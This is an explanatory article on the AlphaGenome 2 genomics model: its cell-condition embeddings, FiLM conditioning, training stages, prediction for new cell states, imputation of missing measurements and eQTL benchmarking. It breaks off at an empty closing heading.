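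Most of the predictions for the liver are tracks, with the same resolutions as in AlphaGenome 1. AlphaGenome 2 adds a track for DNA methylation. This track gives the fraction of DNA copies that are methylated at a given position, so 0.8 means four copies in five.

Single-cell gene expression is also new, and the model returns it as one number per gene instead of a track. Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* gives the unit as counts per million. A value of 50 means 50 of every million RNA molecules counted came from that gene.

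Contact maps and splice junctions describe pairs of positions. A contact map divides the full window into 512 pieces of 2,048 letters each. For every pair of pieces, the model predicts whether they touch more or less often than pieces that far apart usually do. For splice junctions, it predicts how often the cell joins a particular pair of cut ends in the RNA.

One kind of measurement can produce many tracks for the same condition. The 32 histone marks have 43 tracks, because the model treats two ways of sequencing the DNA fragments separately. The 778 transcription factors have 911 tracks. AlphaGenome 2 predicts all of these tracks for the liver, even though laboratories have measured only some of them there.

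Splicing predictions have also become more specific. AlphaGenome 1 predicts how often a splice site is used in each tissue, but gives each position a single probability of being a splice site across all tissues. AlphaGenome 2 predicts both for the chosen condition. It no longer predicts PRO-cap, which measures where newly made RNA begins, so researchers who need that have to use AlphaGenome 1.

To score a variant, the researcher runs the model on both versions of the sequence under the same condition. AlphaGenome 2 returns scores only for the requested condition, so its results are much narrower than AlphaGenome 1's. In the older model's tutorial, one request for a variant on chromosome 22 returns a score for each of 37 nearby genes in each of 667 RNA-seq tracks, or 24,679 scores. With AlphaGenome 2, a researcher who doesn't know which tissue matters has to request many conditions, which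 the software accepts as a list. Google DeepMind still suggests AlphaGenome 1 for scoring a variant in all tissues and cell types at once.

### Reference conditions

Researchers usually choose from a fixed catalogue of reference conditions, which Gayoso and colleagues define as distinct human or mouse tissues, cell lines or cell types. They identify each condition by terms from ontologies, which are standard vocabularies that give each term its own code. The Uberon ontology covers anatomy, and the Cell Ontology covers cell types. For example, lung is UBERON:0002048 and T cell is CL:0000084. Some conditions combine two terms, such as UBERON:0000178_CL:0000907, which joins blood with a kind of memory T cell.

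The codes let the developers match data from different laboratories. If one study labels its cells "T cells" and another "T lymphocytes", both sets of measurements can go under the same condition. The catalogue also groups all the modalities measured for a condition, so bulk RNA-seq and single-cell accessibility from the same cell type can share an entry.

Inside the network, the code only points to a row in a table. The row holds 256 numbers, the embedding of that condition. Training adjusts these numbers together with the rest of the network to help predict the condition's measurements. No single number has a preset meaning, and the table contains no information about which terms are related in the ontology. If two kinds of T cell end up with similar embeddings, it is because similar numbers predicted their data well.

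All the modalities of a condition share one embedding, so each can contribute to it. For example, if a transcription factor opens certain enhancers in a cell type and raises the expression of nearby genes, the accessibility and expression data both push the embedding towards values that make the factor's binding sequence important to the network's predictions.

The network adds a second learned list of 256 numbers, which represents the species:

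*c* = condition embedding + species embedding

The rest of the network receives the sum, *c*. All human conditions share the same species embedding, so it can represent what human cells have in common, and the condition embedding can mainly represent what distinguishes one condition from the others.

Storing a condition this way takes very little space. AlphaGenome 2 has single-cell expression data for 1,943 human conditions, and their embeddings total about half a million numbers. In AlphaGenome 1, each new cell type would have needed its own output weights for every kind of measurement. For a condition outside the catalogue, researchers can have the model compute an embedding from their own single-cell RNA data.

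### How the condition changes the calculation

The embedding acts on the network through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), the technique that Corgi also uses. At every position along the DNA, an intermediate layer holds a list of numbers called activations. Each place in the list is a channel, which can respond to a particular pattern in the DNA. FiLM computes the scale and offset for each channel from *c* and applies them at every position:

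output = scale × activation + offset

Suppose a layer has only two channels, with activations of 2 and −1 at one position. The DNA is the same in both cell types below, but the scales and offsets differ.

| Cell type | Activations | Scales | Offsets | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0, 0.3) | (1.8, 0.2) |
| B | (2, −1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0) | (0.2, −0.9) |

In cell type A, the first channel's value stays almost the same. The scale shrinks the second channel's value to −0.1, and the offset then raises it to 0.2. In cell type B, the second channel keeps most of its value, while the first loses most of its own.

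Later layers can turn this into a different variant effect in each cell type. Suppose that the next layer adds the two outputs and replaces any negative sum with zero, a common step in neural networks. The result is 2.0 in A and, because the sum is −0.7, 0 in B. Now suppose that a variant damages the pattern that the first channel detects, and that channel's activation falls from 2 to 1. In A the outputs become 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1. In B they become 0.1 and −0.9, so the result is still 0. The variant reduces the signal in A by almost half and has no effect on the signal in B, even though the next layer performs the same calculation for both cell types.

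The scales and offsets come from a short calculation, which Gayoso and colleagues give as code. In mathematical notation it is:

*g* = GELU(*a* × *c* + *b*)

scale = tanh(*W*₁*g* + *b*₁)

offset = *W*₂*g* + *b*₂

The network learns separate values of *a*, *b*, *W*₁, *W*₂, *b*₁ and *b*₂ for each FiLM layer, so the same embedding can have different effects early and late in the network. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The function tanh maps any number to the range between −1 and 1. This limits the scale, but not the offset, so the scale can weaken a channel or reverse its sign but cannot amplify it.

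At the start of training, *b*₁ is 1, *b*₂ is 0, and the entries of *W*₁ and *W*₂ are random numbers of around 10⁻⁸. With weights this small, the embedding has almost no influence, so every condition gets a scale of tanh(1), about 0.76, and an offset of about 0. The activations 2 and −1 from the example would become roughly 1.52 and −0.76 in every cell type.

Training therefore begins with a network that makes nearly the same predictions for all conditions. With larger starting weights, each condition would have started with arbitrary scales, and the network would have had to correct these random differences while learning the patterns that all cells share. With tiny weights, the scales become different only as training finds differences between conditions that reduce the error. For the scales in the example, the number inside tanh has to rise from 1 to about 1.47 to give 0.9, or fall to about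 0.10 to give 0.1.

AlphaGenome 2 has a FiLM layer in every convolutional block of the encoder and decoder and in every transformer block. Each comes directly after a normalisation step, which brings the activations to a standard size. The next normalisation step restores that size, so the initial reduction to 0.76 doesn't compound from block to block.

The developers also switched to layer normalisation and a related method, RMS normalisation, both of which rescale each example's activations using only that example's own values. Batch normalisation uses averages over all the examples that the network processes together during training. If those examples came from different conditions, the numbers for a liver sample could depend on whether a neuron or a T cell was in the same batch.

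### Where in the network the condition matters

Gayoso and colleagues tested how much the position of the FiLM layers matters by comparing models that received the condition in different places with an unconditioned model. The unconditioned model predicts all its tracks in parallel, as AlphaGenome 1 does. Supplying the condition only to the output layers or only to the decoder barely improved on the unconditioned model. Most of the gain came from conditioning the transformer and the encoder.

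Experiments on scooby had a similar result. Its cell-specific decoder, at the end of the network, hardly improved on a fixed list of outputs. The two groups used different networks and data, so the result is less likely to be specific to AlphaGenome 2.

One possible explanation is that information about individual enhancers is lost before a late layer can use it. Imagine a gene with two enhancers. Enhancer 1 works only in cell type A, where it gives the gene an expression of 30. Enhancer 2 works only in cell type B, where it gives an expression of 20. In a network with late conditioning, the transformer combines the evidence from both enhancers without knowing the cell type. Suppose that it stores only the total, 50, at the gene's promoter. The decoder can then multiply by 0.6 for A and by 0.4 for B, which gives the right expression in both. But the predictions go wrong when a variant destroys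 enhancer 1 and the stored total drops to 20:

| | Cell type A | Cell type B |
|---|---|---|
| True expression, both enhancers intact | 30 | 20 |
| Late conditioning, both enhancers intact | 30 | 20 |
| True expression, enhancer 1 destroyed | 0 | 20 |
| Late conditioning, enhancer 1 destroyed | 12 | 8 |

The network predicts a 60% drop in both cell types, but the variant should silence the gene in A and leave its expression unchanged in B. The expression data for the intact sequence would not have revealed this mistake. With early conditioning, the encoder can suppress the patterns of enhancer 2 in cell type A and those of enhancer 1 in cell type B before the transformer combines them. The transformer would then store 30 for A and 20 for B, and the network would predict the variant's effect correctly in each.

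A late-conditioned network could avoid the mistake by keeping the two enhancers in separate channels until the decoder. But it would have to do the same for every other enhancer whose activity differs between conditions, and it has a limited number of channels for hundreds of conditions. An early-conditioned network only has to represent what matters in the condition it is predicting for.

For each position, the transformer calculates how much information to take from every other position. In AlphaGenome 1, these amounts depend only on the DNA and the species. FiLM makes them depend on the condition too, which may also help the transformer, because a promoter can then take a lot of information from a distant enhancer in one cell type and little or none in another.

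In AlphaGenome 1, the predicted difference between cell types A and B is (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) · *h*, where *h* describes the position and *w* stands for the output weights. In AlphaGenome 2 it becomes:

predicted difference = *w* · (*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>)

AlphaGenome 2 uses the same output weights for a given kind of measurement in all conditions, but its description of the DNA varies by condition. A variant can therefore change *h*<sub>A</sub> a lot without changing *h*<sub>B</sub>.

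Early conditioning takes more computation when researchers compare cell types. With late conditioning, a network could run its encoder and transformer once for a sequence and repeat only the decoder for each cell type. AlphaGenome 2 has to rerun the whole network for each cell type because the condition alters the calculation from the first layers. Comparing a variant's effects in 100 conditions therefore takes 200 full passes, two for each condition, while a model with parallel outputs needs only two in total.

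Early conditioning alone is probably not enough. Corgi applies FiLM at several points, yet it was no better than Borzoi in cell types that both had trained on. Corgi also differs in other ways, including a shorter input and a cell description that it computes from gene expression, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Gayoso and colleagues attribute AlphaGenome 2's sharper distinctions between cell types to early conditioning combined with more training data.

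### The reference training data

Most of the added data came from single cells. The team took RNA and accessibility measurements from 36 human and mouse studies, many of which had measured both, and combined the cells of each type into pseudobulks. This produced 3,977 new tracks. They also added DNA methylation data for 185 human reference conditions, from both bulk samples and single cells.

The table compares how many human conditions each model has data for, using Google DeepMind's counts.

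| Measurement | AlphaGenome 1 | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk RNA-seq | 285 | 306 |
| Single-cell gene expression | 0 | 1,943 |
| CAGE | 264 | 268 |
| DNase-seq | 305 | 330 |
| Bulk ATAC-seq | 167 | 178 |
| Single-cell ATAC-seq | 0 | 704 |
| Histone marks | 219 | 221 |
| Transcription factor binding | 163 | 181 |
| DNA methylation | 0 | 185 |
| Splice site usage | 282 | 227 |
| Contact maps | 12 | 73 |

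The bulk data grew only slightly, apart from contact maps, and the number of conditions with splicing data fell. Single-cell studies increased the number of conditions with expression data several times over. The number with accessibility data also grew considerably, but single-cell accessibility data covers only about a third as many conditions as single-cell expression data.

Google DeepMind's documentation lists 5,028 human single-cell expression tracks, more than the total of 3,977 pseudobulk tracks for both species and both modalities, because it counts the two strands of DNA separately. Counting each pair of strands once gives 2,514 expression tracks, and adding the 731 human accessibility tracks makes 3,245. The remaining 732 of the 3,977 tracks are presumably from mice.

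The developers formed the pseudobulks from the cell-type labels that each original study's researchers had assigned, so the catalogue divides cells only as finely as those studies did. Where a study separated several kinds of memory T cell, each could have its own condition. But if a study labelled all its T cells simply as T cells, their average went into the training data, and any differences between resting and activated cells were lost. Single-cell data therefore reduce the mixing that affects bulk tissue but don't eliminate it.

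Laboratory methods also affect the data. Some studies sequence RNA from whole cells and others from isolated nuclei, which contain a different mix of RNA. AlphaGenome 2 predicts separate expression values for whole cells and nuclei, and for each version of the sequencing chemistry. For single-cell accessibility, it distinguishes five protocols. Without this separation, a network might learn a difference between two cell types that came only from how two laboratories prepared them.

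All conditions share these outputs, so the network can learn the effect of a protocol from cell types that laboratories measured in several ways. But if only one study has measured a cell type, using only one protocol, the data alone are not enough to separate the effects of the cells from those of the protocol. The embedding could then include some of the study's peculiarities.

During training, the network receives the species' reference genome regardless of which donor the cells came from. If a donor has a variant that changes a gene's expression, the network is trained to predict the changed expression from a sequence without the variant. These effects partly cancel in a pseudobulk from many donors but add noise when there are only a few.

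### Pre-training, refinement and distillation

Training has four stages, and the first three are based on the reference conditions. In pre-training, Gayoso and colleagues trained eight models on the measurements for all the reference conditions. Most of the learning happens in this stage. Each model learns to recognise patterns in the DNA and combine them over long distances. It also learns the embeddings and the FiLM layers that connect them to the DNA patterns. The eight models have the same design but start from different random weights, so they make somewhat different errors.

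In the second stage, condition refinement, the team froze most of each model and continued to train only the condition embeddings and the FiLM layers. The patterns each model had learned to detect stayed fixed, and training adjusted how each condition scales and shifts them.

This extra step may help because embeddings are updated far less often than the rest of the network. Every training example changes the convolutional weights, but a condition's embedding changes only when an example comes from that condition. If training drew evenly from 2,000 conditions, each embedding would change in only one example out of 2,000. Refinement also keeps the rest of the network fixed, so the embeddings don't have to adapt to changing layers as they do in pre-training.

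After refinement, the eight models served as teachers for a single student model. As with AlphaGenome 1, the student was trained by distillation to reproduce the teachers' average predictions for randomly mutated DNA. For example, if the teachers predicted values of 36, 44, 41, 47, 38, 42, 35 and 37 for a gene's expression in one cell type after a mutation, the student would be trained to predict the average, 40.

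Averaging the eight teachers' predictions reduces error less than it would if their errors were independent, because they all trained on the same data and will share some errors. With independent errors of equal size, the average's error would be about 35% of one teacher's (1/√8). If all eight miss a certain kind of enhancer, the average misses it too, and the student learns the same mistake.

The mutations expose the student to altered sequences in each condition, which pre-training on the reference genome does not. Gayoso and colleagues say the aim is to give one model the robustness of the combined teachers and their accuracy on variants.

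Condition refinement has no equivalent in AlphaGenome 1, which has no embeddings for tissues or cell types. In post-training, the fourth stage, the team froze the distilled student and trained extra components that can derive a condition from the RNA of individual cells.

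## Predictions for new cell states and for experiments never done

AlphaGenome 2's training data is like a grid with a row for each condition and a column for each kind of measurement. Most of the squares are empty, because no laboratory has measured everything in every cell type. The model can fill in the empty squares in rows it trained on (imputation). It can also add a row for cells it didn't train on, if a researcher supplies measurements of their RNA. Either ability can fail while the other works. For example, a model might impute methylation well in the liver cells it trained on but do badly on a kind of liver cell that nobody had profiled before.

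### From a handful of cells to a condition

A new cell state has no entry in the table of reference embeddings. Researchers usually fine-tuned earlier models to handle this. AlphaGenome 2 instead computes an embedding from the new cells' RNA, using the components that Gayoso's team added in post-training.

The main component is an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses a cell's expression profile, *x*, with values for thousands of genes, into a much shorter list of numbers, *z*. The decoder then tries to reconstruct the profile from *z*:

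*z* = encoder(*x*)

*x̂* = decoder(*z*)

Training reduces the difference between *x* and *x̂*. Because *z* is too short to store every gene separately, the encoder has to rely on patterns that many genes share. For example, if 200 genes rise together whenever a T cell becomes active, one number can represent all 200. The random gaps in single-cell counts follow no such pattern, so *z* leaves most of them out.

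An autoencoder needs no cell-type labels, so it is easy to train on a very large scale. Gayoso and colleagues used more than 100 million human expression profiles from the public repository CELLxGENE and from the human single-cell studies in their pre-training data. The cells came from 68 tissues, according to *谷歌DeepMind推出AlphaGenome 2* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

The sequence model can't use *z* directly, because its FiLM layers learned to work with a different set of numbers. An adapter therefore converts *z* into an embedding of the kind that the reference conditions have:

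*e* = adapter(*z*)

Because the sequence model stayed frozen, the new components had to produce embeddings that the existing FiLM layers could use. Freezing also protected what the model had learned from other measurements. The new training data contained only RNA, so updating the sequence model might have improved its fit to RNA but worsened its predictions for chromatin.

Suppose an immunologist takes blood from a volunteer a week after a vaccination and finds 40 T cells in a state that the catalogue doesn't include. The immunologist submits the cells' RNA counts, and the software computes an embedding from them and makes one set of predictions for that state. Google DeepMind allows only human cells, up to 256 per call.

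A group of cells gives a more reliable description than a single cell. If sequencing detects a gene in only 10% of the cells that use it, a single cell that uses it has a 90% chance of showing no trace of it. The chance that all 40 cells show no trace is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. But the cells have to be in the same state. If half of the 40 were resting T cells, the prediction would probably describe a mixture of two states.

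To score a variant, the immunologist runs the model on each version of the DNA with the same embedding. Two more runs, using an embedding of T cells from before the vaccination, show whether the predicted effect differs in the new state.

This procedure needs no fine-tuning because the new data enter as an input:

prediction = *f*(DNA, *e*)

A new dataset changes *e*, while *f*, the sequence model, stays the same. Fine-tuning would change *f*, which takes more computation and enough data to avoid fitting noise. Forty cells would be very few for that. Scooby also receives a cell embedding as an input, but Hingerl and colleagues trained it on 63,683 bone marrow cells, so its decoder learned to use only descriptions of cells like those. The collection for AlphaGenome 2's post-training contains 107 million profiles, about 1,700 times as many.

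When researchers supply their own cells, the model also returns a denoised estimate of each gene's expression, which Google DeepMind doesn't offer for reference conditions. Researchers could compare this estimate with their own counts as a rough check. Agreement across all genes would mean little, because most genes behave similarly in related cells. Checking whether the model predicts which genes differ between the vaccinated and unvaccinated samples would be more informative, but still partly circular, because the embedding comes from the same expression data.

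Google DeepMind advises starting with a reference condition, which it says is enough for most uses. It warns that if a researcher's data differ substantially from the training data, the model may miss those differences.

### Tests on new datasets and new cell types

Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2, with embeddings inferred from RNA, works on newly profiled cohorts and rare cell states. They also report that it outperforms models trained directly on those cohorts, including specialised single-cell models and a fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1. In the TenK10K cohort, AlphaGenome 2's recall of causal eQTLs was nearly double that of the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1. The comparison is demanding because a model trained on a cohort can learn the peculiarities of that cohort's cells and laboratory methods.

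Sarah Teichmann, a Cambridge professor who co-founded the Human Cell Atlas, says the most exciting thing about AlphaGenome 2 is that it adapts directly to new single-cell data without retraining. She adds that even a small sample of cells is enough for it to predict how variants act in a newly detected state (文婷, 2026, *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*).

A new dataset doesn't necessarily contain new cell states. TenK10K consists of immune cells from blood, which is one of the easiest tissues to collect and profile, so AlphaGenome 2 almost certainly trained on similar cells from other people. Good results there are strong evidence that the model can predict well for a new cohort, but weaker evidence that it can do so for a cell state unlike those it trained on.

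The comparison in *MUSS* shows how hard it is to test predictions for new cell types. Its developers held both genes and some cell types out of training. For the held-out genes, the table gives each model's correlation between predicted and measured expression, averaged over the four datasets. The comparison did not include AlphaGenome 2.

| Model | Description of the cell | Familiar cell types | New cell types |
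|---|---|---|---|
| Borzoi | None | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| AlphaGenome 1 | None | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| scooby | Cell embedding | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GET | Accessibility | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| EpiBERT | Accessibility | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| MUSS | Accessibility | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Borzoi and AlphaGenome 1 did almost as well on new cell types as on familiar ones, though neither receives any description of the cell. A stable correlation across genes therefore does not prove that a model used such a description. EpiBERT did better on the new cell types than on familiar ones, so the new ones may have been easier for it.

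Models that rely on embeddings may predict poorly for cell types that were not in their training data. On the blood dataset PBMC10K, Scooby's correlation fell from 0.533 for cell types it had trained on to 0.439 for new ones, well below Borzoi's 0.571. Giving a model a description of a new cell type may therefore be worse than giving it none. AlphaGenome 2 trained on far more kinds of cells, so fewer should be new to it, but its predictions could also suffer for a sufficiently unusual cell.

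Subtracting each gene's average gives a stricter test. Corgi did clearly worse in new cell types only on that measure.

Researchers who model other aspects of cells face a similar problem. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs an annual competition to predict how cells respond to perturbations. In 2025, competitors trained and tested their models on one type of embryonic stem cell. The 2026 competition requires predictions for cell contexts their models were not trained on. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes this task as harder and closer to what biologists need. Many of the contexts that matter, such as rare cell types, are difficult or impossible to perturb in the lab.

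### Filling in missing measurements

Imputation applies to conditions already in the catalogue. For example, at least 1,758 human reference conditions have single-cell expression data but no methylation data.

AlphaGenome 1 can't fill such gaps, because the output weights for each track have to be trained on data for that track. AlphaGenome 2 shares the weights for a kind of measurement across all conditions. For most tracks, the prediction for measurement *m* in condition *c* is roughly:

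prediction = *w*<sub>m</sub> · *h*<sub>c</sub>

Here *h*<sub>c</sub> is the network's description of a position in the DNA under condition *c*. Any *w*<sub>m</sub> can be combined with any *h*<sub>c</sub>, including pairs for which nobody has done the experiment.

This works only if an embedding fitted to one kind of measurement is also informative about another. Imagine an embedding with a single number, *t*, and suppose that the network has learned these relationships for a gene and its promoter:

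expression = 10 + 40*t*

methylated fraction = 0.9 − 0.8*t*

It could have learned them from cell type A, where expression is 10 and the methylated fraction is 0.9, and cell type B, where they are 50 and 0.1. For cell type C, only expression is available, and it is 30. Training therefore sets *t* to 0.5 for C, which gives a predicted methylated fraction of 0.5. The real network works on the same principle, but it has 256 numbers per condition and fits them to thousands of genes.

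The example also shows how imputation can go wrong. The promoter in cell type C might be as heavily methylated as in A, so that the true methylated fraction would be 0.9, while an unusually strong enhancer still raises the gene's expression to 30. If no condition with methylation data has this combination, the network could not have learned it.

Google DeepMind labels every predicted track by how much support it has. The table gives examples for an imaginary T cell profiled only by single-cell RNA sequencing.

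| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| observed | The training data include this measurement in this condition | Gene expression, for the sequencing protocol that the laboratory used |
| imputed_supported | Nobody measured it, but the model can impute it from something measured in this condition | Chromatin accessibility inferred from gene expression |
| imputed_exploratory | Google DeepMind has not benchmarked this kind of imputation and advises treating it as a hypothesis | Binding of a transcription factor that laboratories have studied in only a few cell lines |

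The catalogue's summary of each condition can make the data look more complete than they are. It gives each type of output one label, which is "observed" if even a single track has been measured. Transcription factor binding, for example, has 911 possible tracks per condition. Across the 181 human conditions where laboratories have measured binding, that makes 164,891 possible tracks, but the training data contain only 1,709, or about 1%. A researcher should therefore check the label on the particular track as well as the summary.

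The labels also appear on variant scores, where "observed" means that the training data include that measurement for that condition, usually from cells without the variant. The variant's effect is still a prediction. An observed track gives some assurance that the model has learned about the cell type, but not that it correctly predicts the effect of changing a particular DNA letter.

Some missing experiments are harder to predict than others. For splicing variants, Google DeepMind recommends using conditions with observed splicing data or full-length RNA sequencing. This is probably because many single-cell methods read only one end of each RNA molecule, which works well for counting molecules but misses most of the places where the cell has joined pieces of RNA together.

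Imputed tracks are also easy to overrate. An imputed track could closely match a later measurement just because it resembles the average over other cell types, which already predicted accessibility well in the stem cells Aksu and Vingron studied. To show that imputation adds something, researchers would have to hide a measured track during training, predict it, and test whether the prediction is more accurate than the average over other conditions.

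Imputation can still help laboratories plan experiments. If the model predicts that a variant closes an enhancer in one of ten cell types, a laboratory can measure accessibility in that type first. To predict chromatin accessibility in a new cell state, the model must derive the embedding from RNA alone and then impute the accessibility, so errors from the two steps can add up.

### Why the model might work in an unfamiliar state

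The case for expecting good predictions in a new cell state has three premises:

1. A cell's RNA is enough to identify its state.
2. The state determines which regulatory proteins are active.
3. The model has learned how those proteins act on DNA.

If all three hold, a new cell state is a new combination of proteins whose effects the model has already learned. For example, a T cell after vaccination may use the same transcription factors as other active immune cells, but in different amounts. The model wouldn't need to have been trained on that exact state.

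RNA usually identifies a cell type well, which is why biologists classify cells by it. Prediction is harder when two cell states have similar expression but different chromatin. After an infection, some immune cells keep certain enhancers open even when nearby genes are no longer active, which lets them respond faster the next time. At rest, such a cell can have nearly the same expression as one that was never exposed to the infection. If two cells have identical expression, the encoder gives them identical embeddings, so the model predicts the same variant effects in both. More training can't solve this because the input lacks the information needed to tell the cells apart.

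A description based on accessibility, like the one MUSS uses, could tell the two cells apart. AlphaGenome 2's reference conditions could too, if the catalogue listed the two states separately and included accessibility data for each, because training fits a reference embedding to every available measurement. This is another reason to prefer a reference condition where a suitable one exists.

Expression is also an imperfect guide to which proteins are active. Cells often keep transcription factors inactive until a signal arrives. The glucocorticoid receptor, for example, stays outside the nucleus until a stress hormone binds to it, then moves in and attaches to DNA. For the first few minutes, the cell's RNA hardly changes, even though its regulation has already changed. The problem shrinks as the receptor's target genes change their expression, because the encoder can detect that pattern.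 Most single-cell studies collect cells hours or days after a stimulus, so this limitation may matter less in practice.

The premise about what the model has learned is most doubtful for a cell state unlike any in training. Suppose one number in the embedding, *t*, rises with the amount of a certain transcription factor, and the FiLM scale for the factor's binding sequence is tanh(0.5 + 0.5*t*). In the training conditions, *t* lies between 0 and 2.

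| *t* | Scale | Covered by training? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.76 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | Between trained values |
| 2 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.00 | Far outside |

A new state with a *t* of 1.5 lies between conditions that the model has learned to predict, so a scale of 0.85 is probably reasonable. At a *t* of 10, the scale is nearly at its maximum. That might be right, since a cell has a limited number of binding sites, but no training data support it. A very high concentration could also make the factor bind to weaker sites that it does not normally bind, and the network's training data would have included no examples of this.

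The problem is worse if a transcription factor is active only in the new state. The network would not have learned to connect that factor's binding sequence with gene activity, and no embedding could supply the connection. The binding data reduce this risk, but they cover only 772 human factors, about half of those in the genome. Cancer cells and cells from early development are obvious places to look for such failures. A diseased cell that switches on familiar factors in an unusual combination should be easier to predict, though factors can interact in ways that appear only when they are present together.

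Even when all three premises hold, the model doesn't account for a variant's effect on the cell's state, because the software changes the DNA but keeps the embedding fixed. If a variant lowers the expression of a transcription factor, for example, the cell's state changes, and so does the expression of genes that the factor controls elsewhere in the genome. The model can predict the effect on the factor's own gene, but not these further effects.

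### Whether a description of the cell is enough

Sequence models behave inconsistently in new cellular contexts. Nagai and colleagues attribute this to the training objectives, biased coverage in the training data, and evaluations that don't test enough outside familiar conditions. If they are right, adding the cell's state as an input isn't enough, because the signal that all cells share can still dominate training.

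AlphaGenome 2's results partly address this objection. Single-cell data extended its coverage to many more cell types. In comparisons with late-conditioned and unconditioned models, early conditioning helped it separate closely related cells, which suggests that it uses the description. The eQTL tests are better evidence than a correlation across genes, because a model can't predict a variant's effect just by knowing which genes are usually active.

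But a model can predict many eQTLs correctly with little information about the cell, because some variants have the same effect in every cell type. Nagai and colleagues recommend evaluating models separately on the parts of the genome whose regulation differs between contexts. For a new cell state, researchers could similarly test variants whose measured effects differ between that state and its closest relative in the training data. They would score each variant twice, once with the embedding inferred from the new cells and once with the relative's embedding. If the inferred embedding gave no better predictions, the new cells' RNA would have added nothing useful. Hingerl and colleagues made a similar comparison in their normoblast test of scooby, but for expression levels rather than variant effects.

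## Tests on causal variants in immune cells

Gayoso and colleagues tested AlphaGenome 2's variant predictions on eQTLs from TenK10K, the Australian single-cell project. At a cut-off where nine in ten flagged variants were causal, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants, compared with 16% for a version of AlphaGenome 1 fine-tuned on single-cell data. The meaning of these figures depends on how geneticists decide that a variant is causal and which other variants the model has to distinguish it from.

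### The people and cells in TenK10K

TenK10K aims to map genetic variation and gene activity in the immune cells of 10,000 people, according to Vanguardia's *¿Cómo un mapa de millones de células inmunitarias podría abrir un camino* (2026). *Rare and common genetic variants shape single-cell immune gene expression* (Cuomo, Spenceley and colleagues, 2026) describes the first phase, in which researchers sequenced the whole genomes of 1,925 people and the RNA of more than five million of their blood cells. They divided the cells into 28 immune cell types, with an average of at least 2,600 cells per donor, or about 90 per type. Blood contains far more of some types than of others, so many donors contributed only a few cells of the rarest ones.

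Cuomo and colleagues modelled the counts from individual cells instead of using pseudobulks, which gives more statistical power. *Efficient and accurate mixed model association tool for single-cell eQTL analysis* presents the program for this, SAIGE-QTL. Leaving out adjustments for age, sex and the like, its model is roughly:

count in one cell ~ Poisson(*m*)

log *m* = *a* + *b* × (number of copies) + *u*

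The Poisson distribution describes counts of random events, so it allows for the many zeros in single-cell data. The term *u* is a donor's deviation from the average, shared by all of that donor's cells. Without it, 90 cells from one person would count as 90 independent observations, and the program would report eQTLs that don't exist. The term *b* still measures the variant's effect, but on a logarithmic scale, so if *b* is 0.1, each copy of the letter raises expression by about 10.5%.

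On the earlier OneK1K cohort, SAIGE-QTL tested each gene against the single-letter variants that lie within a million letters of it and whose rarer letter makes up more than 5% of copies. It detected eQTLs for 5,894 genes, 42% of them in only one of 14 cell types.

TenK10K has nearly three times as many genes with a detected effect. Cuomo and colleagues found probable common regulatory variants for 83% of the 21,404 genes they tested. *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases* reports 154,932 eQTLs for common variants across the 28 cell types. About half of the effects appeared in only one or a few types, though Cuomo and colleagues note that they derived their specificity threshold from the data.

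### How fine-mapping labels a variant as causal

SuSiE, a widely used fine-mapping method, treats a gene's expression as the sum of several effects, each produced by exactly one variant. *Integration of Expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE* gives the model as:

*y* = *Xb* + *e*

*b* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*<sub>K</sub>

Here *y* lists the gene's expression in each donor, *X* lists how many copies of a given letter each donor has at each variant, and *e* is noise. Each of the lists *b*₁ to *b*<sub>K</sub> has a single non-zero entry, at the variant that produces that effect. If the region has *p* variants, each has a prior probability of 1/*p* of being that variant.

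The data then shift these probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of three candidate variants affects a gene, and that the data bring their probabilities of being causal to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Geneticists call the smallest group of variants with a combined probability of at least 95% a 95% credible set. Here it contains the first two variants. The causal variant is probably in the set, but it can still be hard to tell which member it is.

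How far the causal variant pulls ahead depends on the strength of the eQTL and on how closely the neighbours follow it. For two variants, one of them causal, the probability that fine-mapping gives the causal one is approximately:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*z*²(1 − *r*²) ÷ 2))

Here *z* is the causal variant's slope divided by its standard error, and *r* is the correlation between the two variants across donors. The formula leaves out random variation, which would move real results up or down.

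| Correlation between the variants | Strong eQTL (*z* = 10) | Weaker eQTL (*z* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | More than 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A test that includes only variants with a probability above 0.9 keeps three of these eight cases. The variants in the other five are also causal, but the statistics can't establish that. The causal variants in such a test are therefore mostly strong eQTLs without near-identical neighbours. A model's recall on them may not generalize to weaker eQTLs, whose smaller effects are probably also harder to predict.

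### From labels to a benchmark

A benchmark also needs non-causal variants. Researchers commonly count variants with a probability above 0.9 as causal and those with a very low probability, such as below 0.01, as non-causal. They usually pick non-causal variants near the same genes, or at similar distances from a gene, because variants close to the start of a gene are much more likely to affect it. Without this matching, a model could score well by favouring variants near genes, even if it could not predict how a change in the DNA sequence affects a gene. Variants in the same credible set would be the hardest to tell apart, but they have no reliable labels.

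The model scores each variant for the gene and cell type in question. Researchers rank the variants by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, and flag those above a cut-off. They then calculate:

precision = causal variants flagged ÷ all variants flagged

recall = causal variants flagged ÷ all causal variants

With a lower cut-off, a model finds more of the causal variants (higher recall), but usually a larger share of the variants it selects are non-causal (lower precision). Two models are hard to compare if one has better recall and the other better precision. Setting each model's cut-off so that its precision is 90% leaves only recall to compare.

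### How AlphaGenome 2 compared with other models

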